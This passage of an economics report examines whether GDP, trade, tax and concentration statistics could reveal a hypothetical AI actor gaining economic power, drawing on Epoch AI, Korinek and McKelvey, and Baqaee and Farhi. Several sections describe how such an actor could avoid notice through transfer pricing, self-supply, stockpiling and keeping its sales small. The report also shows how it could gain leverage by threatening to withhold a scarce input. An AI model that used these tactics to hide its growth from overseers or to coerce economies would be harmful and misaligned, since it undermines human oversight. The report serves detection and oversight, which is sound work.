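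The ratio of profits to wages would be much harder to interpret for an AI actor. In a tax haven, $800 of profit on $100 of wages is suspicious because people do the work in most industries. An automated factory with two caretakers might have an even higher ratio and actually earn all of that profit. Investigators could still use the ratio to decide where to look, but they would have to check for machines on site to distinguish a shell office from the most productive factory in the country.

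The correction that Guvenen and his co-authors used has the same weakness. It divides up profits by payroll and outside sales, so it would assign an AI actor's output to the places where the actor had its few employees and its customers. The formula doesn't include the location of data centres or robot factories.

### Would an AI actor behave like a multinational?

A company that ran on AI would want to save tax like any other, and the known patterns might reveal it. An actor that mainly wanted to avoid attention would set its prices differently. In the two-country example, raising the fee from $30 million back to $80 million moves $50 million of profit out of the low-tax country and costs $7.5 million in extra tax, or 15 cents for every dollar moved. If the tax rates were equal, it would cost nothing. An actor could spread its profits over many countries in unremarkable amounts, and the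 list of havens would not help anyone find them.

Tax inspectors might not help much either. Their job is to stop profits from leaving the country, and few object when too much profit comes in. An actor willing to overpay tax slightly in some countries would mostly have to satisfy the authorities in the countries it was moving profits from. Those authorities would have to dispute the prices of AI models and machine designs without any outside sales for comparison. Large multinationals must also give tax authorities a breakdown of their profits and staff by country. This makes it riskier to spread profits dishonestly, but not to spread them using prices that are merely debatable.

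The biggest difference is in sales to outsiders. A multinational can move its value added around but can't make it vanish, because outsiders have paid for the final product. When a group keeps what it makes, there is no such payment, and its value added can vanish. Suppose an AI actor's factory in Country A pays $20 million in wages and buys no inputs to build robots, then ships them to a sister company in Country B that will use them to build more robots.

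| $ million | Robots invoiced at 100 | Robots invoiced at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added in A | 100 | 30 |
| Investment in B | 100 | 30 |
| Imports into B | 100 | 30 |
| Combined GDP of A and B | 100 | 30 |

B's GDP is the same at either price, because the investment and the imports cancel out. Combined GDP falls by $70 million, and there is no customer payment to check it against. Profit shifting among ordinary multinationals leaves world GDP about right but distributes it wrongly among countries, whereas here the world total is wrong too.

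Statisticians would struggle to correct the price if nobody else made or bought such a robot. The lower price cuts the factory's profit from $80 million to $10 million, so the tax office in A would be one of the few outside bodies with both the motive and the legal power to object. If the AI actor were the government of A, nobody in A would have that motive, and foreigners would have to rely on what B's customs office recorded when the robots arrived.

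## Would trade data show the concentration?

Customs offices at least record a robot shipped between two sister companies, but they miss some of the largest earnings in the AI industry. Nvidia, a factoryless producer, designs most of the world's AI chips in the United States, pays contractors abroad to make them, and sells them to other foreign companies before they reach an American port. It sells to unrelated companies at market prices and publishes its profits every quarter, so if trade data fail to show what it earns, the cause is how statisticians collect the data, not concealment by Nvidia.

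### Nvidia's missing export

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) follows one chip through three sales at hypothetical prices. Nvidia sends its design to manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC and pays them $10,000 for the finished chip. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker. An American data centre then buys the server for $50,000 per chip. If nobody buys any other inputs, the manufacturers and the server maker each add $10,000 of value, and Nvidia adds $30,000.

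| $ per chip | Correct entries for US GDP | Entries US statisticians make |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's investment | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Export: Nvidia's sale to the server maker | +40,000 | 0 |
| Import: Nvidia's purchase from manufacturers | −10,000 | 0 |
| Import: the finished server | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| **Effect on GDP** | **+30,000** | **0** |

The chip was outside the United States when Nvidia sold it, so no customs form recorded the sale as an American export. When statisticians subtract the server's full $50,000 price, they subtract the $30,000 that Nvidia added along with the foreign work. Subtracting the full price would be right if the accounts had already counted Nvidia's sale as an export.

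This would happen even if the chip never came to the United States. If the server maker sold to a data centre in Japan, American investment and imports would both be zero, and GDP would still be $30,000 too low.

American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year. Net imports of the same equipment have risen by almost the same amount, so the two nearly cancel out in GDP, which led Epoch AI to look for an error. Using Nvidia's American operating income as a stand-in for the missing value, Epoch AI estimates that official figures have recently understated annualised GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Official growth in the latest quarter was 1.5%.

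If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the error would reach 1.78 points by the end of 2028. With American GDP at around $35 trillion, the missing profit would have to rise by roughly $600 billion in a year, which is a very large increase for one company and about five times what Nvidia earned in the United States in all of 2025. As with profit shifting, measured growth is too low only while the missing profit is rising relative to GDP.

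### Looking for the money

Nvidia's earnings could have been recorded in another category of exports, so Epoch AI checked the plausible ones. Goods exports of computers and peripherals did rise, from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to more than $150 billion by 2026, but imports rose far more, to nearly $600 billion. Most of the new exports were foreign-made chips and parts that had entered the United States and then left again, often for Mexico, where companies such as Foxconn assemble them into servers and send them back.

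Exports of intellectual property rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65% of that increase came from tax havens such as Ireland and Switzerland. Nvidia's contractors are mostly in Taiwan, and Nvidia pays these contractors rather than charging them for its designs. Exports of computer services didn't jump to match Nvidia's growth, and Nvidia mainly sells goods.

The remaining category is merchanting, which covers only goods that a company buys and resells abroad in the same condition, without bringing them home. Nvidia's chips don't qualify because it buys bare pieces of silicon from TSMC and has other contractors package and test them before it sells them. The whole category comes to less than $1 billion a year.

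BEA told Epoch AI that tracking changes of ownership is "more challenging" than tracking goods across a border, and that neither customs forms nor other sources cover these foreign sales. The wording is almost identical to that of *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014), a Q&A that BEA published twelve years earlier. The reply explains why the sales are missing, but the part Epoch AI quotes doesn't give their size.

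Taiwan doesn't record the value either, even though the chips leave from there. Taiwanese statisticians adjust their trade figures for ownership, so they count only what Nvidia pays TSMC and other local companies. The value therefore appears in no country's GDP.

| GDP, $ per chip | Taiwan | Server maker's country | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
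| If the US recorded Nvidia's sale | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The trade figures don't balance either. Taiwan records exports of $10,000, the server maker's country records imports of $40,000 and exports of $50,000, and the United States records imports of $50,000. World imports therefore exceed world exports by Nvidia's $30,000. An investigator could in principle look for this gap, but world trade totals never match exactly, and an error this size could easily go unnoticed among the others.

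### How firm is the estimate?

Gross domestic income (GDI), the income-side measure of GDP, includes Nvidia's profits and wages, but comparing it with the spending-side figure doesn't reliably reveal the missing value. Nvidia's profits should have made GDI higher than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, but it was 0.9% lower. The income figures have larger errors of their own, such as income that people don't report to the tax authorities, and reliable income data take longer to arrive.

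The spending side also includes part of Nvidia's contribution, because the cost of designing a chip counts as investment in research. Epoch AI compares this to a furniture factory whose construction counts toward GDP but whose furniture doesn't.

This affects the earlier example of an AI company that brings chip design in-house. In that example, GDP fell by the designer's $30 profit because we assumed the designer sold its $50 chip at home. Suppose the designer instead sells the chip abroad, and the AI company imports it for $50. The investment and the import cancel out, so only the $5 of design work adds to GDP. In-house design also adds $5, so recorded GDP doesn't fall, because it never included the designer's profit.

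Operating income is only a rough proxy for the missing value. Some chips may enter the United States at cost, in which case GDP already includes the margin Nvidia adds afterwards, and operating income overstates what is missing. But operating income also leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production and shipping, which is part of its value added. Epoch AI could not tell which error was larger.

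Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't create the same gap. Apple imports iPhones at roughly what it pays the factory and sells them at a markup in the United States, so its margin counts in GDP. When it sells abroad, a foreign affiliate usually sends the margin home as a payment for intellectual property. Adding the other large American chip designers to the estimate barely changes it. The researchers had an AI agent examine all 414 detailed industries in the American accounts, and it attributed about $140 billion of missing value to semiconductors and $4 billion to everything else. They spot-checked its work and warn against relying on the $4 billion figure.

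### The rule the United States declined

The new international manual, BPM7, has an explicit rule for factoryless producers like Nvidia. According to the IMF's *Chapter 10 Goods Account*, such a company controls production and supplies the design without charging for it, while a foreign contractor buys most of the materials and makes the goods. The chapter's example is a company that buys finished sportswear from its contractor for 7 and sells it in a third country for 28. The company's home country should record an import of 7 and an export of 28, even if the clothes never enter the country.

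As a rough test, the design and brand should be worth at least as much as the contractor's charge after materials. Nvidia passes easily in the chip example, where its design and brand are worth $30,000 and the contractor's charge after materials is at most $10,000. If Nvidia owns the silicon and another company packages it, the arrangement may count as "processing" instead, but the chapter still treats the final sale as a goods export.

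The previous manual, BPM6, already called for recording trade by ownership. BEA said in July 2014 that it had no plans to adopt this in its core accounts, given the "paucity of necessary data".

The following month, *2017 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Revision* (2014), a notice from the White House budget office (OMB), dropped a separate plan to reclassify factoryless producers as manufacturers by 2017. American statistical programmes placed these companies in wholesale trade, as *The Scope of U.S. “Factoryless Manufacturing”* (Bayard, Byrne and Smith, 2014) describes. Officials had tested questions for identifying such companies in the 2012 economic census, but follow-up interviews showed that companies answered them inconsistently.

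The notice also mentions about 22,000 public comments. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that iPhones assembled in China and sold in Europe would count as American manufactured exports. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *A Step in the Right Direction*, more than 40 members of Congress signed letters raising concerns.

The critics were right that, under the ownership rule, American exports of manufactured goods can rise sharply without anyone building a factory in the United States. Epoch AI suggests recording the markup as an export of intellectual property instead. This would add the same amount to GDP and avoid the argument about manufacturing, but it would depart from the international rules. Either change could take years, since BEA needed five to implement the last revision. In May 2025, British statisticians were still seeking advice on how to record factoryless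 producers (UK Statistics Authority, 2025).

Under the ownership rule, Nvidia's value would no longer be missing from world GDP, but an investigator would still have a problem because the value would appear wherever Nvidia chose to register its designs. Ireland already follows this rule, which is how a few companies' designs could raise Irish GDP so much in 2015.

### Four readings of the AI boom

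Economists who have estimated AI's contribution to American growth treat the imported hardware in different ways.

When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, they made the usual assumption that imports add to the trading partner's GDP, which is wrong for Nvidia's margin. In a footnote, they do warn that the accounts may understate the value added of American companies that produce hardware abroad if exports of services don't fully include those companies' profits. Epoch AI's search suggests that no export category fully includes them.

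At the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, combined software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and then subtracted net imports of computers. The accounts don't separate computers for businesses from those for households, so they scaled the trade figures down:

share counted = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

If a country imported $900 billion of capital goods and $600 billion of consumer goods, splitting its computer imports in the same proportion would count 60% of them as capital goods. That share is probably too low during an AI boom, because households don't buy servers.

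Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate that AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. The estimated net contribution for the next quarter was 0.73. If Nvidia's missing value was worth 0.3 points in both quarters, the true contribution was about three times the estimate in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.4 times the estimate in the next.

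Goldman Sachs also found a gap in September 2025. Its analysts used companies' revenues to estimate that AI had added $160 billion to the economy, of which official GDP included only $45 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). They attributed the gap to BEA's treatment of semiconductors as intermediate inputs, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*.

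That treatment omits nothing from GDP if the chip ends up in a server that statisticians count as investment, because the server's price includes the chip. But if statisticians mistake the equipment itself for an input, a risk that Carpinelli and colleagues also mention, they would subtract a $50,000 import without adding any investment, and GDP would be $50,000 too low. In Epoch AI's example, they record the investment correctly but miss the export.

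Goldman's analysts also subtracted foreign sales of equipment that American companies produced abroad. This appears to remove much of the value that Epoch AI says is missing, so the two gaps may be largely separate.

| Estimate | Period | Effect on annualised growth, percentage points | Nvidia's margin on sales abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 | Subtracted with imports |
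| Goldman Sachs | 2022 to mid-2025 | 0.3 in total, 0.1 in official GDP | Apparently left out |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025, first of 2026 | 0.14 and 0.73 | Subtracted with imports |
| Epoch AI | Recent quarters | 0.3 missing from official GDP | The whole of the estimate |

Goldman's 0.3 is AI's whole contribution to growth, while Epoch AI's 0.3 is only the part that official figures leave out.

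### What customs forms reveal

Trade data are much better at showing the build-out of data centres than at showing who profits from it. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to sort American product codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Their imports had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports.

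*Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) lists cooling equipment, electrical gear and refined copper, as well as chips, among the 645 codes in the top group. Imports in the top and bottom groups followed nearly identical trends before 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2025 goods deficit would have been about $194 billion smaller if trade in AI-related goods had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023.

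A divergence that large is hard to dismiss as noise, although importers also rushed to bring goods in ahead of tariffs in 2025, and plenty of copper is used outside data centres. The United States publishes trade figures fairly quickly, about five weeks after each month ends. But the figures group shipments by product and country, so a reader cannot tell whether one company or fifty bought the servers.

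Customs forms contain one clue about ownership, because importers and exporters must mark every shipment "R" if the buyer and seller are related and "N" if they are not. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Documentation*, a 5% voting stake makes the two parties related for imports, while the threshold for exports is 10%. The bureau doesn't fill in the answer when a company leaves the box blank, so its published shares of related-party trade are slightly too low.

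Trade between related companies made up 42.8% of American goods trade in 2025, or about $2.4 trillion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Goods Trade* (2026). It accounted for 49.0% of imports and 33.1% of exports, and computers and electronics were the largest category of related-party imports. Related-party trade grew by only 2.1% that year, while total trade grew by 4.8%. These totals show little sign of AI companies bringing foreign suppliers into their corporate groups, but cars, chemicals and oil make up a large part of them and could easily mask such a change.

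Figures for one product from one country would be more useful. Suppose the United States imports $200 billion of servers from Mexico, of which $40 billion comes from related companies. An AI actor then buys a Mexican manufacturer that supplies another $60 billion. The related share rises from 20% to 50%, though the servers are the same. If the actor later becomes more self-sufficient by moving the factory to Texas, imports fall to $140 billion and the related share drops to 29%, erasing most of the increase that could have revealed the concentration.

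Ownership is also a poor guide to control in this industry. Nvidia directs much of what its manufacturers do, but a contract doesn't make two companies related parties, and goods sold abroad don't go through US customs. A 5% stake can make a shipment count as related-party trade without giving the owner much control. When the companies do belong to one group, the value on the customs form is only a transfer price.

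Customs officers know the importer's name, so a government could add up one actor's shipments from the customs forms. The public gets only totals, which are published late. The Census Bureau published the 2025 related-party figures on 7 July 2026, when shipments from January 2025 were more than 17 months old.

### An actor that makes everything at home

If an AI actor makes its own chips, machines and electricity in one country, uses them there, and sells nothing abroad, trade data would show none of its production. Before it reaches that point, its imports could fall even as its production grows. Suppose it builds 1,000 machines with $50,000 of imported parts in each, and a year later builds 4,000 with $5,000 of imported parts in each. Its production quadruples while its imports fall from $50 million to $20 million, so someone watching the customs data might wrongly conclude that its growth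 had ended.

No country is close to this point in AI hardware, and the actor would probably depend on a few imports for some time.

| Import | Why the actor would still need it | How it could stop appearing |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and memory | Few companies can make them, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea | The actor opens its own chip factories |
| Chipmaking tools | Even a country with chip factories relies on foreign tools | The actor copies the tools, or has bought enough |
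| Minerals | Few countries mine everything that electronics require | The actor uses domestic mines, recycling or a stockpile |

Chips and memory are the easiest to recognise, because so few suppliers make them. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Korean export records would therefore capture a large share of any build-out abroad that relied on foreign memory. Economies differ considerably in how much they depend on foreign chips. Carey of Epoch AI estimates in *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (2026) that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a supply shock as the United States.

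Trade in chipmaking tools would probably give the earliest warning, because a factory's owner has to install them well before the factory can produce many chips. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs expertise that is hard to replicate. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it ships only dozens of them a year. Dutch officials would know where those machines went even if the actor controlled its own country's customs office. But older tools have many buyers, and a machine already in the country creates no new trade record, however heavily its owner uses it.

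Trade data on minerals is much less informative. An unusual rise in copper imports could come from power lines, housing or a trader betting on prices, and a large country may mine its own copper. Minerals are also easy to store. If an actor stockpiled three years' supply and then doubled its capacity every year, it could grow eightfold after the last shipment appeared in the trade data.

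## Can an actor grow powerful while its share of GDP stays small?

An AI actor's share of GDP could stay small while its economic power grew, even if statisticians fixed every problem described so far and recorded all of its output at market prices under the right owner's name. This is because the share depends on what buyers pay. The actor's prices might fall almost as fast as its output rose, and other producers might pay very little for something they could not operate without.

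### Measuring AI output from electricity use

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how fast American AI production is growing. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They started with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, because a given mix of chips does more computing when it draws more power. They used each chip type's power rating and share of the installed stock to work out how many hours it ran. They multiplied those hours by the chip's speed to get the amount of computing, and by its hourly rental price to get a value in dollars.

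| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, million H100-equivalents | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Value of the computing, $ billion | 37 | 90 | 219 |

Computing more than tripled each year, while its value grew by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025. The value is an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent at the lowest contract rates, so it includes computing that companies did on their own chips. A separate estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, put the growth in value at 291% and then 166%.

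Better algorithms also let the same chips do more. To measure this for inference, the economists used prices from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. For each level of benchmark performance, they tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. But models were also using about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of a given piece of work fell by about 94%, to a sixteenth of its level a year earlier. Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold a year, which gives:

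growth in volume = 2.4 ÷ (1/16) ≈ 39-fold

The training figures are based on an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. On that basis, training output grew almost ninefold a year. Combined inference and training output grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or about 24-fold each year.

Statistical offices almost never make adjustments this large. In fast-moving industries such as semiconductors, they treat a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as exceptional.

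### An island that trades with people

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all the data centres and AI labs on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services, and invests by training new models. Its GDP is the value of its final products minus its imports.

| AI GDP, $ billion | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
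| Training (investment in models) | 18.5 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −1.9 | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **41.9** | **250.7** |

New chips and data centres add nothing to the total, because the island imports them. The economists reached the $164 billion by valuing AI services, including free chatbots, at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing, not by adding up what customers paid.

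The island's GDP was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of American airlines and less than 1% of American GDP. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, were getting much worse. If electricity prices stayed the same, the island had to deliver 16 times as much AI work as a year earlier to buy the same amount of electricity. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to "immiserizing growth", in which a country expands its exports so much that their price collapses and it gains little or nothing.

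The comparison is overstated for these two years, though, because AI GDP still grew by about 145% a year in dollars. Relative to American GDP, it rose from about 0.15% to 0.8%. If it kept growing that fast, it would reach about $3.7 trillion in 2028, which would be hard to overlook. Falling prices have so far slowed the rise in AI's share but haven't stopped it.

Whether the share keeps rising depends on how much more AI work buyers purchase as its price falls. If the price falls to a sixteenth of its earlier level and buyers purchase only four times as much, their spending falls by three-quarters even though output has quadrupled.

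### How much of the growth is real?

Adjusted for quality, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, more than the American economy produced in 2023. But nobody would have bought that much AI work at 2023 prices. The figure measures how much benchmark performance the island supplied, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. People may use a powerful model for a simple task that a weaker one could do just as well.

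The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly objects to the 2,000% figure because extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point, and much less beyond it. If the improvement users valued was equivalent to inference prices falling to a quarter of their previous level each year, rather than a sixteenth, inference output would have grown about tenfold in 2025, and total AI output by around 830%. Without counting better algorithms at all, the growth in computing was 214%.

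The economists also assumed, based on anecdotal reports, that computing was split equally between training and inference. This assumption affects the result less than the benchmarks do. Output growth in 2025 would have been about 1,500% if inference used a quarter of the computing, and about 3,000% if it used three-quarters. Over that range, AI GDP in dollars would have been between $229 billion and $273 billion.

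Growth in computing is more useful for detecting economic power than the quality-adjusted figure, because an actor can control computing, and estimating it doesn't require judging how useful the models are. Computing more than tripled in a year when AI GDP rose less than 2.5-fold. However, these are totals for a whole sector and don't show who controls the chips.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025 if all the quality improvements in AI had passed straight into final products. They treat these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that poor measurement of AI changes headline GDP much today. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find little sign of an unmeasured boom. They report that companies producing AI models now account for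 a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, but that AI's effect on national productivity still seems small.

### Could AI follow the path of computer chips?

Semiconductor prices fell in a similar way for decades. Each generation of chips cost much less than the last for the same performance, so the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while its output grew enormously.

Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to differ from faster chips if it replaces labour. Faster chips made workers more productive, but people still had to use them, which limited how much the whole economy could gain. An AI system that does the job itself removes that limit. Buyers might then compare its price with a person's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. If an AI system can do the work of a $30-an-hour employee and there isn't enough computing to meet demand, its owner could charge close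 to $30 an hour, even if running it costs only $1.

Prices would then fall more slowly or even rise, and the growth in capacity would start to appear in GDP. A government watching the actor's share of GDP might see little change for years and then a sudden jump, which would be a poor warning because the actor would already have built the capacity.

Investors seem to be counting on a jump in AI's share of the economy. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025, and argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy. An actor that borrows heavily to expand therefore can't keep its sales small for long, unlike one that expands using its own machines.

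AI's share of GDP might shrink even as AI takes over most of the work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest task, or "weak link", holds back the rest. In one of their scenarios, people keep a small set of tasks that machines never learn. Machines do almost everything else, yet labour's share of GDP eventually rises to 100% because the human tasks are the only scarce ones left.

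The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, determines how far AI's share of income falls. If it is below 1, people spend less in total on an input as it becomes cheaper relative to the others. Suppose AI and human work each earn half of national income, with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI work grows 100-fold and human work stays the same, AI's share drops from 50% to about 1%, while total output almost doubles.

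In another of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines eventually take over every task, and capital's share rises to 100%. Yet output per person is much the same in both scenarios for the first 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth figures which one was under way. The results are very preliminary, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past industries had automated.

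In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, partly for the same reason. Such growth would require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If they instead spend the savings on things that still need human work or scarce materials, the automated part of the economy becomes too small a share of GDP to raise overall growth much.

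In the example with the 1% share, slow growth and a shrinking share would wrongly reassure anyone who used GDP to measure power. National output would fall by half if the amount of AI work went back to its original level.

### Why a small share usually means a small effect

Economists often do treat a small share as a sign of small importance, and they have a theorem to support this. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed how changes in one producer's productivity affect the whole economy:

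percentage change in GDP ≈ (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

The data-centre operator in this report's first example has sales of $100 million in an economy with a GDP of $180 million. If it produces 1% more computing from the same inputs, the economy gains $1 million of computing, about 0.56% of GDP. The formula uses sales rather than value added because the improvement raises the operator's whole output, including the share of its value that covers electricity.

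The theorem assumes competitive markets, so it is a poor fit for an actor that dominates its market. It is also a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses Walmart and the American electricity industry to illustrate the problem. Each has sales of around 4% of GDP. If Walmart closed half its shops, people could shop elsewhere, but factories, hospitals and other shops can't easily run on half the electricity. Hulten's theorem doesn't capture this difference, since it implies that an equally large loss of productivity would do equal damage in either.

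When an input is hard to replace, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of spending grows as it becomes scarcer, and each further loss reduces output more than the one before. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979 as oil-producing countries restricted supply, and oil production fell about 13% relative to its trend. With the 1972 share, Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi used the average of the two shares, 4.7%, and estimated the loss at 0.61%, almost three times as much.

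### Losing an input that costs 2% of GDP

For an economy that can't move workers or machines between industries, Baqaee and Farhi give a formula that works for losses of any size. Suppose an AI actor supplies an input that accounts for 2% of GDP, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. If A is the fraction of the input that remains, then:

output = (0.02 × A⁻⁴ + 0.98)^(−1/4)

Output starts at 1. If half of the input disappears, A⁻⁴ is 16, the sum in brackets is 1.30, and output falls to 0.937, a loss of 6.3%. The first-order rule multiplies the 2% share by the natural logarithm of A and gives a loss of only 1.4%.

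| Part of the input lost | Loss of output, first-order rule | Loss of output, full formula | Input's share of GDP afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 36.4% | 84% |

The first-order rule is close enough for a 10% loss of the input, but for a 75% loss the true damage is 13 times what the rule predicts. The input's share of GDP shows how important it is only after the supply has been cut. An actor that could credibly threaten to withhold three-quarters of the input would have a great deal of power while its share was still 2%.

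The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Losing three-quarters of the input would reduce output by 5.7% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 2.0% if it is 2. Baqaee and Farhi cite estimates close to zero for substitution between the materials and services that businesses buy, at least over a few years. The elasticity for AI is probably higher now, because most of its users could go back to working without it. It would fall if companies let go of the people who knew how to do the work without AI.

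The loss would also shrink over time. If workers and machines could move freely into making the missing input, it would fall from 36% to about 5%. That might happen within a few years for an ordinary product, but it would take much longer if the actor controlled the only factories that could make the chips.

The example also assumes that nobody else supplies the input. Baqaee and Farhi point out that industries are usually hard to substitute for each other, while companies within an industry are usually easy to substitute. A customer of one AI company can often switch to a competitor, so losing one company might do little damage even if losing all of AI would be a disaster.

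An IMF article (2026) on financial services argues that an alternative provider with 10% of the market may be enough for a medium-sized country to withstand much of the pressure that a dominant power can apply. American officials nonetheless often find it reassuring that China provides only a small fraction of the world's financial services. Suppose the AI actor supplies 90% of the input and withholds all of it, and the other suppliers can't expand. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy loses about 15% of its output, whereas the formula gives a loss of 100% without the other suppliers. But a 10% alternative isn't always enough. With an elasticity of 0.2, the economy still loses 73% of its output.

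Trade economists have built similar ideas into measures of political leverage. *International Power* (2025) measures one country's leverage over another by how much of each product the target imports from it, with more weight on products that are hard to replace. The target can also threaten to retaliate, so the side that needs the other less has the advantage. An AI actor that buys memory chips and electricity from outsiders is vulnerable to their threats too. As it makes more of its own inputs, it becomes less vulnerable, and its purchases disappear from the statistics.

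### Are the buyers getting a bargain?

A more optimistic explanation for a small share is that buyers are getting most of the benefit. If a company used to pay $16 for a task and now pays an AI company $1, it saves $15, and the AI company has to cover its costs out of the $1. Korinek and McKelvey think AI is probably worth far more to consumers than they pay for it, particularly as many use it for free. A seller with real power would be unlikely to cut its prices by 94% a year.

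This is a strong argument about the AI industry of 2025, when several companies were competing for customers. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because the price index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, and several companies may offer models at that level. A new top level doesn't enter the index until the month after it appears. If an actor kept its best model to itself, the index would leave it out.

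Gains for buyers do not rule out gains for owners. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the AI transformation may barely show up in statistics but could still widen wealth inequality.

People can also depend on something that sells at a low price. Most households would pay far more for electricity than they do, and would be in serious trouble without it. This dependence doesn't give electricity companies control of the country, because governments regulate them and they need their customers' money. Dependence gives an actor power only if it can afford to stop selling and nobody can force it to continue.

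Investigators could tell the two explanations apart by looking at how the price of AI responds when supply briefly falls, perhaps because of a power cut or chip shortage. In the example with a 2% share, losing 10% of the input reduces output by only 0.3%, but it raises the input's price by 67% if the elasticity is 0.2, compared with 5% if the elasticity is 2. A minor interruption could therefore show how much damage a major one would do, provided prices are free to change. Many AI customers pay a fixed subscription, so investigators might have to look instead at rental prices for computing, or at how many customers switched to another supplier and how long it took them.

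Investigators would also need to know how much spare capacity the competitors had and whether they all rented computing from the same owner, in which case they would not be independent alternatives.

We also need to know how much of its output the actor keeps. If it sells nearly everything at falling prices, its customers are probably getting most of the gains. If it uses a growing share of its computing to train models and design machines for itself, its sales could stay small while no one else benefits. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, training makes up 40% of what the island produces before they subtract its imports, but this follows from their assumption that training uses half of the computing. They had almost no data on the real split.

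## Would measures of corporate concentration identify the actor?

AI's share of GDP covers a whole sector, so it can't show which company is gaining power. Measures of corporate concentration start with data on individual companies.

The simplest is a market share, which is one company's sales divided by all sales of the same product. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) combines all the shares in a market by squaring them and adding up the squares:

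HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

When shares are measured in per cent, the index is close to 0 for a market of thousands of tiny companies and 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large companies. Four companies with 25% each produce an HHI of 2,500, while one with 70% and three with 10% each produce 5,200. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain.

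Economists also measure concentration without defining a market. They compare a company's sales or value added with GDP, or calculate the largest companies' share of all corporate assets.

### Comparing a company with a country

Around 2000, critics of globalisation often said that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies. They had ranked companies by sales and countries by GDP. Sales, like gross output, count the same inputs more than once, and GDP doesn't.

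De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big are the Big Multinational Companies?*, repeated the ranking using value added instead of sales. General Motors had sales of $185 billion in 2000 but value added of only $42 billion. The number of companies in the top 100 fell to 37, and only Walmart and Exxon made the top 50.

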